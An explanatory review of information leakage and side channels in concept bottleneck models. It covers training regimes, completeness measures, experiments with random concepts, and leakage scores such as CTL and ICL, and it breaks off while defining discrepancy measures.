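# Concept leakage and side channels in concept-based AI models: how accuracy is recovered outside the named concepts

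## Concept bottlenecks and the accuracy lost when the concept list is incomplete

A concept-based model is a neural network that predicts answers from properties people can name. An ordinary image classifier predicts "tiger" directly from a photograph's pixels, while a concept-based model first scores named concepts, such as "stripes", "fur" and "scales", and then predicts the animal from those scores. A user can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that are wrong. However, the list of concepts rarely covers everything that matters, so a model confined to it tends to make more mistakes than an unconstrained one. Many models recover the lost accuracy by using information from outside the list. Some of this information is carried in the concept scores, which researchers call leakage, and some takes a separate path from input to answer, called a side channel.

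Systems that recognised faces and animals through named attributes existed by 2009, but networks trained directly on the answers soon outperformed them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with a method that can adapt any neural network. One layer is resized to have one unit per concept, and an added training term pulls each unit towards its concept. The later layers receive only these units as input, hence the name "bottleneck".

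### Two halves and three ways to train them

The layer splits the network in two. The concept predictor *g* maps an input *x* to a vector of concept scores, and the label predictor *f* maps the scores to an answer, so the whole model computes *f*(*g*(*x*)). Each training example needs an input *x*, the true concept values *c* and the correct answer *y*. A score may be soft (a continuous number such as 0.83) or hard (rounded to present or absent).

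Koh and colleagues described three ways to train the halves. In independent training, *g* learns to predict the concepts from photographs while *f* learns, separately, to predict the answer from the true concept values. The two halves meet only at test time, when *f* receives predicted scores of a kind it never had in training. Sequential training starts with the same *g* but fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces, so *f* can adapt to its quirks. Joint training fits both halves at once by minimising

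error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ is a number the developer chooses. Here the error in the answer flows back through *f* and adjusts *g* as well. As λ shrinks towards zero the model becomes an ordinary classifier, and as λ grows very large it approaches the sequential model.

Koh and colleagues compared the regimes with a standard network on two tasks. The first was to identify the species in Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour as the concepts. The second was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs.

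| Training | Signals that reach the concept predictor | Input to the label predictor in training | Bird species wrong | Knee grade error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Concept labels | True concept values | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| Sequential | Concept labels | Predicted scores | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Joint | Concept labels and answers | Predicted scores | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Standard network | Answers | No concept scores | 17.5% | 0.441 |

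Koh and colleagues found that the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on knee X-rays. It lowered accuracy on bird photos by more than six percentage points under independent and sequential training, but joint training recovered most of that loss. They note that the joint model "is allowed to modify the concepts to improve task performance".

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, shrank the knee model's bottleneck to a single concept. They compared the results with a "concept oracle", a predictor given that concept's true value. The oracle's error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 depending on the concept, and the independent and sequential models had similar errors. The joint model's error was between 0.44 and 0.50 whichever concept they chose, almost as low as with all ten. No single concept's true value predicts the grade that well, so the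 jointly trained score must have carried other information.

### Correcting a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept score with the correct value at test time. Suppose a dim photograph of a tiger gets a "stripes" score of 0.2 and the model predicts "bear". A user who can make out the stripes sets the score to 1, the label predictor runs again, and the prediction changes to "tiger". Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts on the knee x-rays cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

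The effect of interventions also depends on how the model was trained. Interventions helped independent models most, which makes sense because their label predictors were trained on true concept values. A joint knee model with a λ of only 0.01 got slightly worse when true values replaced its concept scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) therefore treats interventions as a test as well as a convenience, because a model whose answers do not improve with corrections is probably not using the concepts as an expert would.

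A correction can add only information that the list can express. If the list consists of "stripes" and "fur", no correction will help the model distinguish a snake from a frog, because neither animal has stripes or fur.

### What it means for a list to be complete

Information theory provides a way to measure that gap. The entropy of an unknown quantity Y is its uncertainty in bits, given by H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If tigers, bears, snakes and frogs are equally common in a collection of photographs, the animal's identity has an entropy of 2 bits, and two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to determine it.

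Mutual information, written I(Y;C), is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about Y. Let C be the true values of "stripes" and "fur". Tigers have both and bears have only fur, so the concepts identify the animal in half the photographs. In the other half, snake and frog remain equally likely. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, down from 2 bits, so I(Y;C) is 1.5 bits.

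If the photograph X always shows clearly which animal it is, then photograph and concepts together supply the full 2 bits. The difference is what the photograph adds once the concepts are known:

I(Y;X|C) = I(Y;X,C) − I(Y;C) = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 bits.

A concept list is complete when this quantity is close to zero. Adding "scales" to the list would make it exactly zero, because snakes have scales and frogs do not. Espinosa Zarlenga uses this definition and credits the idea behind it to *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019).

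Yeh and colleagues instead check whether a set of concepts is enough to explain an already trained network. Their score takes the best accuracy obtainable from the concept scores, subtracts the accuracy of random guessing, and divides by the full model's accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. With "stripes" and "fur", a predictor gets 75% of the four animals right and guessing gets 25%, so against a perfect model the score is two thirds. They also give an example in which omitting one concept lowers the score from 1 to 0. The answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of concepts is present, and each concept is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the others. A predictor that lacks any one concept can therefore do no better than guess.

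Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a full score on an accuracy measure does not show that the concepts hold all the relevant information. Suppose the concepts make "tiger" 80% likely, and adding the photograph would raise that to 95% in half the cases and lower it to 65% in the rest. The best guess is "tiger" in every case, so the photograph does not improve accuracy even though it adds information about the label. They propose the ratio I(Y;C) / I(Y;X,C) instead, which is 0.75 for the four animals and reaches 1 only when I(Y;X|C) is zero.

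*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) uses "task leakage" to mean that I(Y;X|C) is above zero. This blurs the distinction between how much a model could gain from information outside the concept list, which I(Y;X|C) measures, and whether the model uses that information. The quantity depends on the data and the choice of concepts, so it has a value before anyone trains a model.

Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept lists the normal case. Labelling every training example with many concepts is expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept that a later task will need. Methods that generate concept lists automatically are still less accurate than unconstrained networks in their own published evaluations. The knee x-rays are an exception because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade.

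### The legibility cost

The accuracy lost by using a concept list is the accuracy of an unconstrained model minus that of a predictor that receives only the true concept values. In the example with four animals and two concepts, the loss is 100 − 75 = 25 percentage points. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with the list cut from 85 concepts to 9. The unconstrained network reached 92.5% and a linear classifier on the true concept values reached 76.2%, a loss of about 16 points.

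The definition uses true concept values to separate the limits of the vocabulary from errors in detecting the concepts. A bottleneck model that predicted the nine concepts itself and passed them on as hard values reached only 68.2%. Most of this further eight-point loss probably comes from errors in detecting concepts in the photographs, which a longer list would not fix by itself.

Human annotations can hold information that the input lacks, so a model given the true concept values can be more accurate than an unconstrained network. When Marcou and colleagues cut the CUB list to 22 concepts, the true values still supported 84.9% accuracy, against 64.8% for the unconstrained network. This happened because Koh and colleagues had taken a majority vote within each species and given every bird of that species the same concept values. A bird photographed from behind is still labelled with its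 species' belly colour, and the labels together nearly identify the species.

A concept list can be incomplete even when the bottleneck raises accuracy. Marcou and colleagues added unlabelled units to a model, which then exceeded 90% accuracy with all 22 concepts corrected. This suggests that the photographs contained information missing from the 22 concepts.

The choice of labels can even turn the bottleneck's loss of accuracy into a gain. Given the full list of 112 concepts with one set of values per species, a classifier identifies every bird correctly. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) instead used the values annotators had marked for the same concepts in each photograph. Their best classifier reached 37.5%, far below the more than 70% reported for widely used concept models. A single crowd worker annotated each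 photograph, so the labels contain errors, and Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the middle of a reference band, not as a ceiling.

### Three ways to win the accuracy back

The earlier model, which has only the concepts "stripes" and "fur", cannot tell snakes from frogs. Its developers can add "scales" to the list. Someone has to think of the concept and label the training photographs for it, but afterwards the named concepts account for every answer.

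The model can also recover the lost accuracy through leakage. Under joint training, the concept predictor may score "fur" at 0.02 for snakes and 0.08 for frogs. Both values round to "absent", so the concept term in the training objective barely penalises them, but the label predictor can use the difference to tell the two animals apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes this to the design, in which training requires each unit to predict its concept but does nothing to keep other information out.

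Developers can instead add a side channel. For incomplete concept lists, Koh and colleagues suggested a direct connection from the input to the answer, but noted that it may also carry information about the listed concepts. When a user changes one concept, the answer may then still depend on the old information about it. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the label predictor relies entirely on the side channel.

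All three remedies can bring the model to 100% accuracy, so test accuracy alone does not reveal which one was used. After leakage or a side channel, the true values of "stripes" and "fur" are still enough for only 75% accuracy. The incomplete list therefore loses as much accuracy as before, but the test results no longer show the loss. A user who looks up why the model answered "snake" finds "no stripes, no fur", which is correct but applies equally to a frog.

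Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, built a case in which the performance lost by omitting a concept is known exactly. Three independent concepts decide the answer, which is "yes" when at least two of them are present, but the model has units for only two. The true values of two concepts allow an AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) of at most 0.875, and a network given those values reached it. The jointly trained two-concept model scored 0.999. Someone who saw only the 0.999 would wrongly conclude that two concepts were enough.

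Concept accuracy, the other figure that developers usually report, is an unreliable sign of leakage. In one experiment by Saralajew and colleagues, on a model that scores each concept from a small patch of the photograph, joint training raised the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. But in the original bird experiments of Koh and colleagues, the joint model got slightly fewer concepts wrong than the sequential one (3.1% against 3.4%) and named more species correctly. Those experiments used per-species concept labels, and as Saralajew and colleagues point out, a model that recognises the species can get every such label right without any evidence of the concept in the photograph.

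## How soft concept scores carry information beyond their concepts

Suppose a model has "fur" as its only concept and must tell tigers from bears. Both animals have fur, so the concept's true value is "present" in every photograph, and a label predictor that receives it can only guess. Suppose also that the concept predictor scores tigers at 0.9 and bears at 0.6. Both scores round to "present", so a user who checks them finds no mistake. But the label predictor receives the unrounded scores and can learn to predict "tiger" whenever the score is above 0.75. The score therefore carries one bit of information about the label that the concept's true value doesn't.

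Even a very simple label predictor can use the difference. One example is a linear layer, which multiplies the score by a weight and adds an offset, followed by a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which turns the result into a probability. With a weight of 20 and an offset of −15, the predicted probability of "tiger" is σ(20 × 0.9 − 15) = σ(3) ≈ 95% for the tiger's score of 0.9 and σ(20 × 0.6 − 15) = σ(−3) ≈ 5% for the bear's score of 0.6.

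A hard score holds at most one bit. If the label predictor can distinguish soft scores that differ by 0.01, each score has about 100 distinguishable values and can hold up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, enough to identify one of 100 classes.

### Why joint training rewards leakage

Whether leakage helps in joint training depends on λ, the weight on the concept error. The usual error measure for yes-or-no predictions is cross-entropy, which equals −ln p when the model gives probability p to the correct value. With equal numbers of tigers and bears, three concept predictors compare as follows.

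| Score for tigers | Score for bears | Concept error | Answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The first predictor gives every animal the same score, so the label predictor can only guess. The second has a higher concept error but a much lower answer error, and its total error is lower than the first's when λ is below about 2.2. The third has almost no concept error and the same answer error as the second, because a larger weight in the label predictor (300 instead of 20) offsets the smaller gap between scores. Its total error is lower than the first's for any λ below about 63. For comparison, Margeloiu and colleagues trained their joint model of bird species with a λ of 0.01.

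They were the first to document the problem, using the knee x-ray models with a single concept, and they blamed joint training. They argued that training a concept predictor only on concept labels does not reward it for learning anything about the answer. They also used a method that attributes an answer to its inputs to compare how important each bird concept was in different models. The sequential model's importance scores agreed moderately with those of a predictor given the true concepts (R² = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the joint model's agreed less (R² = 0.24).

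However, the knee results suggest that joint training was not the only cause. For nine of the ten concepts, the sequential model's error was 0.02 to 0.09 lower than that of the predictor given the true concept value, and for the tenth the two tied. The sequential model's concept predictor was trained without knee grades and made mistakes about the concepts, so the model should have done slightly worse than the predictor given the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues considered the two sets of results similar, but the nine differences were larger than the variation between training runs, which was below 0.01.

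### Leakage when the concept predictor never sees the task

Mahinpei and colleagues tested sequential training soon afterwards with concepts that could not help with the task. The task was to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, as odd or even. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so a label predictor given their true values could reach no more than 50% accuracy, but one trained on the soft concept scores reached 69%.

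Soft scores can carry extra information because of how a concept predictor computes them. The predictor divides the space of images into a "present" side and an "absent" side, and an image's score depends on how far it lies from the boundary. Training rewards the predictor for putting each image on the correct side, but does not require all images on one side to get the same score. A predictor that has correctly learned that no image shows a 4 can still give some digits slightly higher scores for "4" than others.

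Mahinpei and colleagues found that those small differences correlated with the first principal component of the images, the direction along which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for the "is a 4" score and −0.67 for the "is a 5" score. Position along that direction is enough to tell odd digits from even ones with 86% accuracy. So the concept predictor had no information about the task, but its scores preserved a feature of the images that happened to be useful for the task.

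They also built a dataset with only two input features so they could plot the effect. Every point had exactly one of three concepts, and the boundary between the two answers cut across the concepts.

| What the label predictor receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept values | 74.5% |
| Concept scores, squeezed between 0 and 1 by a sigmoid | 89.5% |
| Concept scores, without a sigmoid | 95.9% |
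| The two original features | 99.3% |

Without a sigmoid, the plotted scores looked much like the original data. The concept predictor had only mildly distorted the arrangement of the points, so the label predictor could find nearly the same boundary as before. The sigmoid distorted the arrangement more and made the task harder. The three concepts were equally relevant in both cases, but adding the sigmoid changed accuracy by more than six points. The accuracy of a soft model is therefore a poor measure of how relevant its concepts are.

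Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the geometry to its simplest form. One of their datasets has four clusters of points, centred at different heights:

| Height of cluster | Concept | Answer | Sigmoid of height |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Absent | A | 0.12 |
| −1 | Absent | B | 0.27 |
| 1 | Present | A | 0.73 |
| 2 | Present | B | 0.88 |

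A horizontal line at height 0 separates points that have the concept from points that don't. Knowing whether the concept is present does not help predict the answer, because each side of the line has one cluster for each answer. But the score rises with height, so each of the four clusters gets a different score, which is enough to determine the answer.

Lockhart and colleagues trained a concept predictor on this dataset and gave its scores to a label predictor. The label predictor finds the three training examples with the closest scores and takes a majority vote of their labels. This method needs no training, so its accuracy reflects what the scores contain. Averaged over 20 runs, soft scores gave 85.6% accuracy and rounded scores gave 49.5%. On a second dataset, in which the concept was absent from every example, the figures were 98.1% and 47.4%. On a version of the odd-or-even task, they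 were 67.3% and 50.5%.

Some of the information that a soft score adds is related to its concept. In another of their datasets, every example with one of the two answers lies in a region where nobody could determine whether the concept is present. A score near 0.5 is correct for these examples, and the uncertainty it represents indicates the answer. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with rounded scores. This is still leakage by the usual definition, because the score contains information that the concept's true value lacks. A concept predictor can therefore leak even if its probabilities are perfectly accurate, and a gap between soft and hard accuracy does not show which kind of extra information is responsible.

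### Why three early remedies failed

Mahinpei and colleagues examined three remedies, the first of which was to train the concept predictor without the task. The second was to give the model a spare unit with no concept label, in the hope that it would capture any missing concept and leave the named units clean. They tried this on their task with three independent concepts, only two of which are labelled for the model. They measured how well each unit's score predicted each concept, using AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A clean unit would have an AUC close to 1 for its own concept and 0.5 for the others.

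Without the spare unit, the two named units predicted the missing concept with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. Adding the spare unit lowered these only to 0.68 and 0.69. The spare unit did not reliably learn the missing concept itself. Its AUC was 0.4 ± 0.4, so its content varied greatly between runs, and in some runs it also held information about the two named concepts.

Leakage also persisted when the concept list was complete. When the model had labels for all three concepts, each unit still predicted the other two with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.67, although the concepts were independent in the data. A spare unit or an extra label lets the model encode information elsewhere, but nothing in the joint objective removes that information from the existing units.

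The third remedy was concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin published in 2020. It aligns chosen dimensions of a network's internal representation with named concepts and removes the correlations between dimensions. Mahinpei and colleagues trained such a model to say whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left "is a 3" without a label. The model passed the purity checks that Chen and colleagues had proposed, yet a small network that received any single dimension could identify any of the three digits with over 95% accuracy.

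They give two reasons. First, the purity checks reduce each dimension to one number per image, but the rest of the network receives a grid of values, one for each region of the image, which can hold much more information. Second, removing the correlation between two quantities does not make them independent. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, X and X² have zero correlation, but X determines X².

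### How a long concept list can reproduce everything

Each leak so far involved at most a few scores. More information tends to leak as the number of scores grows, and Mahinpei and colleagues measured this using concepts with no meaning. They drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and labelled each image by which side of each boundary it fell on. They then trained concept predictors on these labels and used the predictors' outputs to tell whether a digit (0, 1, 6 or 7) was even. The table gives averages over ten runs.

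| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard values | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A network that received all 784 pixel values reached 99% accuracy. Accuracy with soft scores rose steadily towards that level, while accuracy with hard values levelled off at about 78%. Rounding therefore blocks much but not all of the information, because the answers to many arbitrary yes-or-no questions still roughly locate an image.

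For one common type of model, algebra shows when the leak becomes total. Many recent concept models avoid the expense of concept labels by using a pretrained vision-language model such as CLIP, which turns both images and phrases into lists of *d* numbers called embeddings. The score for a concept is the similarity between the image's embedding and the phrase's embedding. If *z* is the image's embedding, scaled to a standard length, each score is a weighted sum of the entries of *z*, and the phrase supplies the weights. All *k* scores together are

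*s* = *Cz*,

where *C* is a table of numbers with one row per concept and *d* columns.

Without a bottleneck, a linear classifier computes its class scores directly from the embedding as *Vz*, where *V* is a table of weights. With the bottleneck, a linear label predictor computes *Ws* = *WCz*. It can match the classifier's scores exactly if *C* has *d* independent rows, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The *d* equations for those rows then have exactly one solution for *z*, which is a linear function of the concept scores, *z* = *Rs*. Setting *W* = *VR* gives *Ws* = *VRs* = *Vz*, the same class scores as without the bottleneck.

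Suppose *d* = 2, the image's embedding is (z₁, z₂), and the two concepts are "harbour" and "teaspoon", with scores s₁ = z₁ + z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − z₂. Suppose also that the unconstrained classifier answers "tiger" when 3z₁ + z₂ is positive. Since 2s₁ + s₂ = 3z₁ + z₂, a label predictor that gives "harbour" a weight of 2 and "teaspoon" a weight of 1 makes identical predictions, but its explanation for "tiger" would cite the harbour and teaspoon scores. The calculation doesn't use the concepts' names, so *d* phrases about tigers would give no higher accuracy than *d* phrases about cutlery, provided the embeddings in each set are linearly independent.

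When the list has fewer than *d* concepts, the scores miss some of the information in the embedding. If the concepts are random directions, *k* of them capture on average a fraction *k*/*d* of the squared length of any given set of classifier weights. Similarly, *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that when a linear classifier on random, untrained concept scores imitates a classifier on the full embedding, the expected error falls linearly as *k* grows and reaches zero at *k* = *d*. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measured directly how well the embedding can be recovered from random scores. As the number of scores grew, the recovery error fell steadily and classification accuracy approached that of a model without a bottleneck.

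The result requires both the concept scores and the label predictor to be linear. If each score passes through a sigmoid, the embedding is still recoverable in principle, because a sigmoid can be inverted, but a linear label predictor can no longer recover it exactly. The result also concerns what a label predictor could learn, but training may not find the necessary weights, especially if many phrases have similar embeddings.

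### Random phrases as concepts

Experiments with meaningless vocabularies give very similar results. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared bird attributes written by the language model GPT-3 with phrases of one to five random English words. With lists of 512 concepts, models using the random phrases identified bird species as accurately as models using the attributes.

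Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, state the general result as a proposition. If linear boundaries can separate the classes in the embedding, a number of random concepts proportional to *d* will, with high probability, keep them separable. They tested this with random phrases from an English word list and a version of CLIP that has 512-dimensional embeddings. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, 8 phrases gave 63.5% accuracy, 64 gave 89.8% and 512 gave 92.6%. A linear classifier on the embedding itself reached 94.6%.

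Far fewer than 512 phrases were enough to recover most of the accuracy. Ten classes that CLIP already separates well probably differ along relatively few directions, and even a small random sample of scores captures much of that difference. Wang and Paschke also compared random phrases with concepts that a language model had written for each task, using a method called LaBo. For each dataset, the two lists were the same length.

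| Images | Concepts on the list | Random phrases | Concepts written for the task | No bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 60 | 89.2% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 200 | 68.5% | 71.0% | 77.5% |
| UCF-101 (101 human actions) | 202 | 79.2% | 84.6% | 95.0% |
| CUB (200 bird species) | 400 | 52.2% | 65.1% | 71.7% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 400 | 68.8% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
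| ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) | 1,000 | 72.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

Only the ImageNet-1K list has more concepts than the embedding has dimensions, and the choice of concepts made no measurable difference for that list. On the shorter lists, relevant concepts did better than random phrases by 1 to 13 points. The gap was largest for birds, whose species often differ in small details that random phrases are likely to miss. The 2023 experiment found no gap for birds with 512 concepts. This is consistent with the choice of concepts no longer mattering once the list is about as long as the embedding, but a comparison across two papers is only weak evidence.

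Even where relevant concepts helped, random ones accounted for most of the accuracy. For example, on CIFAR-100, a model using random phrases reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 1% for guessing, and relevant concepts added only 2.5 points. High accuracy with relevant concepts is therefore weak evidence that a model uses their meaning, unless the same model does much worse with an equal number of random phrases.

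### The linearity problem

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same weakness as an architectural flaw, the "linearity problem". One of their examples is Label-Free CBM, an influential method from 2023. It trains one linear layer to turn an image network's embedding into concept scores that imitate CLIP's, then a second to turn those scores into an answer. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the model is a linear classifier on the embedding.

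They trained linear models of this kind on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, using two vocabularies unrelated to the images. One consisted of random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and the other of words from the Wikipedia article on Roman law. Both models exceeded 85% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the embedding.

Linear scores make the concept layer mathematically redundant only when the concept list is long enough to cover the embedding directions that matter. A model with two linear layers and only two concepts can use at most two directions of the embedding, so the bottleneck still restricts it. Tapli and colleagues' conclusion that linearity makes the layer redundant therefore does not hold for short lists.

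Tapli and colleagues' solution is to make the concept predictor non-linear by splitting it into two layers with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, between them. After this change, the vocabulary clearly affected accuracy. On ImageNet100, random strings lowered it by roughly 25 points compared with relevant concepts. But the non-linear models scored about 82% with relevant concepts, which suggests that random strings still supported well over 50% accuracy, where guessing would give 1%. The non-linear layer therefore seems to have reduced leakage but not eliminated it. This is consistent with earlier experiments by Mahinpei and colleagues, whose concept predictors were also non-linear and still leaked. Tapli and colleagues call for further tests of leakage in the final version of their model, which also learns from the outputs of an unconstrained classifier.

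### Training on shuffled concept labels

A random phrase still has a consistent relationship to the images, because CLIP gives similar images similar scores for it. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) removed even that relationship by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that each image received another image's complete set of labels. Each concept remained as common as before and occurred with the same other concepts, but the labels no longer had any connection with the image or its class. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance.

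The test on CIFAR-100 used 892 concepts, and chance was 1%. Park retrained four kinds of model on the shuffled labels:

| Model | How it represents concepts | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concept bottleneck | Yes-or-no values | 1.0% |
| Latent-class model (Park's own) | Yes-or-no values, with groups of concepts that tend to occur together | 1.0% |
| Stochastic concept bottleneck | Yes-or-no values drawn from correlated scores | 5.0% |
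| Label-Free CBM | Continuous scores | 65.3% |

Label-Free CBM had reached 64.8% with the correct labels, so destroying the meaning of all 892 concepts did not lower its accuracy. Shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn, and the resulting scores probably differ only slightly from image to image. But Label-Free CBM rescales every score to the same spread, which magnifies small differences, and its linear label predictor can then combine hundreds of them. In the hard model, by contrast, a concept with no learnable pattern tends to get the same value for every image, so the label predictor cannot use it to tell images apart.

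Park had to change Label-Free CBM to run this test because its filter, which discards any concept the network fails to learn, would have removed the entire list. The 65.3% therefore shows how much information arbitrary scores can carry, not how the unmodified method would behave with wrong labels. The filter is probably less effective against random phrases. A network can learn to predict CLIP's similarity score between an image and "hboxpfschan", so this meaningless concept could pass the filter.

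## How leakage is measured

Measuring leakage requires test examples with true concept labels. Most measures compare how much information about the answer is in the predicted concept scores with how much is in the true concept values. The comparison can be in bits or in prediction accuracy, and can take the scores one at a time or together.

### Scores for single concepts and for pairs

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores that several later papers have adopted. For concept *i*, with true value cᵢ and predicted score ĉᵢ, the concepts-task leakage score (CTL) is

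CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)).

This difference is the additional information the predicted score holds about the answer *y*, as a fraction of the answer's entropy. A negative difference means that the concept predictor has lost information, which indicates poor concept learning, not leakage, so the formula replaces it with zero. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

The interconcept leakage score (ICL) applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

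ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

Some concepts really are related (most animals with beaks also have feathers), so the second term subtracts the relationship between their true values. A model's ICL is the average over pairs of concepts.

The four animals from earlier make a convenient example. Here the model has leaked the difference between snakes and frogs into its "fur" score.

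| Animal | Probability | True "fur" | "Fur" score | True "stripes" | "Stripes" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1/4 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Bear | 1/4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Snake | 1/4 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Frog | 1/4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.05 |

The answer has an entropy of 2 bits. The true value of "fur" always leaves two animals possible, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(c;y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. The "fur" score leaves two animals possible only when it is 0.95, which happens half the time, so I(ĉ;y) = 2 − ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits. The CTL for "fur" is therefore (1.5 − 1)/2 = 0.25. The "stripes" score separates the same animals as the true value does, so its CTL is 0, and the model's average CTL is 0.125.

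The ICL is zero. The two concepts' true values share 0.31 bits, and so do their scores, but the "fur" score has a higher entropy than the true value (1.5 bits against 1). The first term is therefore 0.28 and the second is 0.35. Their difference is negative, so the formula replaces it with zero. Leaked information about the answer can thus enlarge the denominator and hide a small amount of interconcept leakage.

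Real scores are continuous, so researchers must estimate these quantities from samples. Parisini and colleagues use the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger estimator, which uses the distances from each example to its nearest neighbours (three, in their case). *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates CTL from smoothed distributions, which allows it to be used as a penalty during training. The paper also divides both terms of the ICL by the entropies of the predicted scores, so its ICL figures are not comparable with those of Parisini and colleagues. Even with a single formula, the ICL depends partly on the estimator, because the entropy of a continuous score depends on how finely it is measured.

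### Information beyond all the true values together

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as a conditional quantity:

I(y;ĉ|c) = H(y|c) − H(y|ĉ,c),

where *c* and ĉ now stand for all the concepts at once. In the example, the true values leave half a bit of uncertainty and the scores remove it, so the leakage is 0.5 bits. The concept predictor computes the scores from the photograph, so this quantity can never exceed I(Y;X|C), the information missing from the concept list. Here the two are equal, which means that the scores contain everything that the list lacks.

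If the list is complete, the conditional quantity must be zero, even if the "fur" score also encodes whether the animal has scales. CTL would count this extra information as leakage, because it compares the "fur" score only with the true value of "fur". The conditional quantity shows whether the scores as a whole contain anything the vocabulary cannot express, but it can miss a score that no longer matches its own label.

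Estimating I(y;ĉ|c) directly is impractical with a long concept list, because 112 yes-or-no concepts have 2¹¹² possible combinations. Ragkousis and Parbhoo approximate it with decision trees, which predict an answer by asking a sequence of yes-or-no questions. They first train a tree on the true concept values. Each branch ends in a group of examples that the tree cannot usefully divide any further. They then let the tree continue with soft scores, asking for example whether the "fur" score is above 0.05. If this divides a group *s* into *s*₁ and *s*₂, the leakage in that group is approximately the information gained:

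H(y in s) − [ (|s₁|/|s|) H(y in s₁) + (|s₂|/|s|) H(y in s₂) ],

where |s| is the number of examples in the group. For the group of snakes and frogs, the gain is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. The group makes up half the collection, which gives 0.5 bits overall, as before.

The tree also shows which examples and which concept the leakage affects. However, the method needs a decision tree as the label predictor and enough examples in each group. It also uses soft scores only for concepts already on the branch and true values for the others, so it misses leakage through those other concepts.

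Two further conditional measures apply to models that have unlabelled units as well as concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga proposed the conditions behind them, and Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expressed them as discrepancies:

Δ_S = | I(Y;X|C) − I(Y;Z|C) |

Δ_L,i = | I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ) − I(Y;Ĉᵢ|Z,Ĉ₋ᵢ) |.

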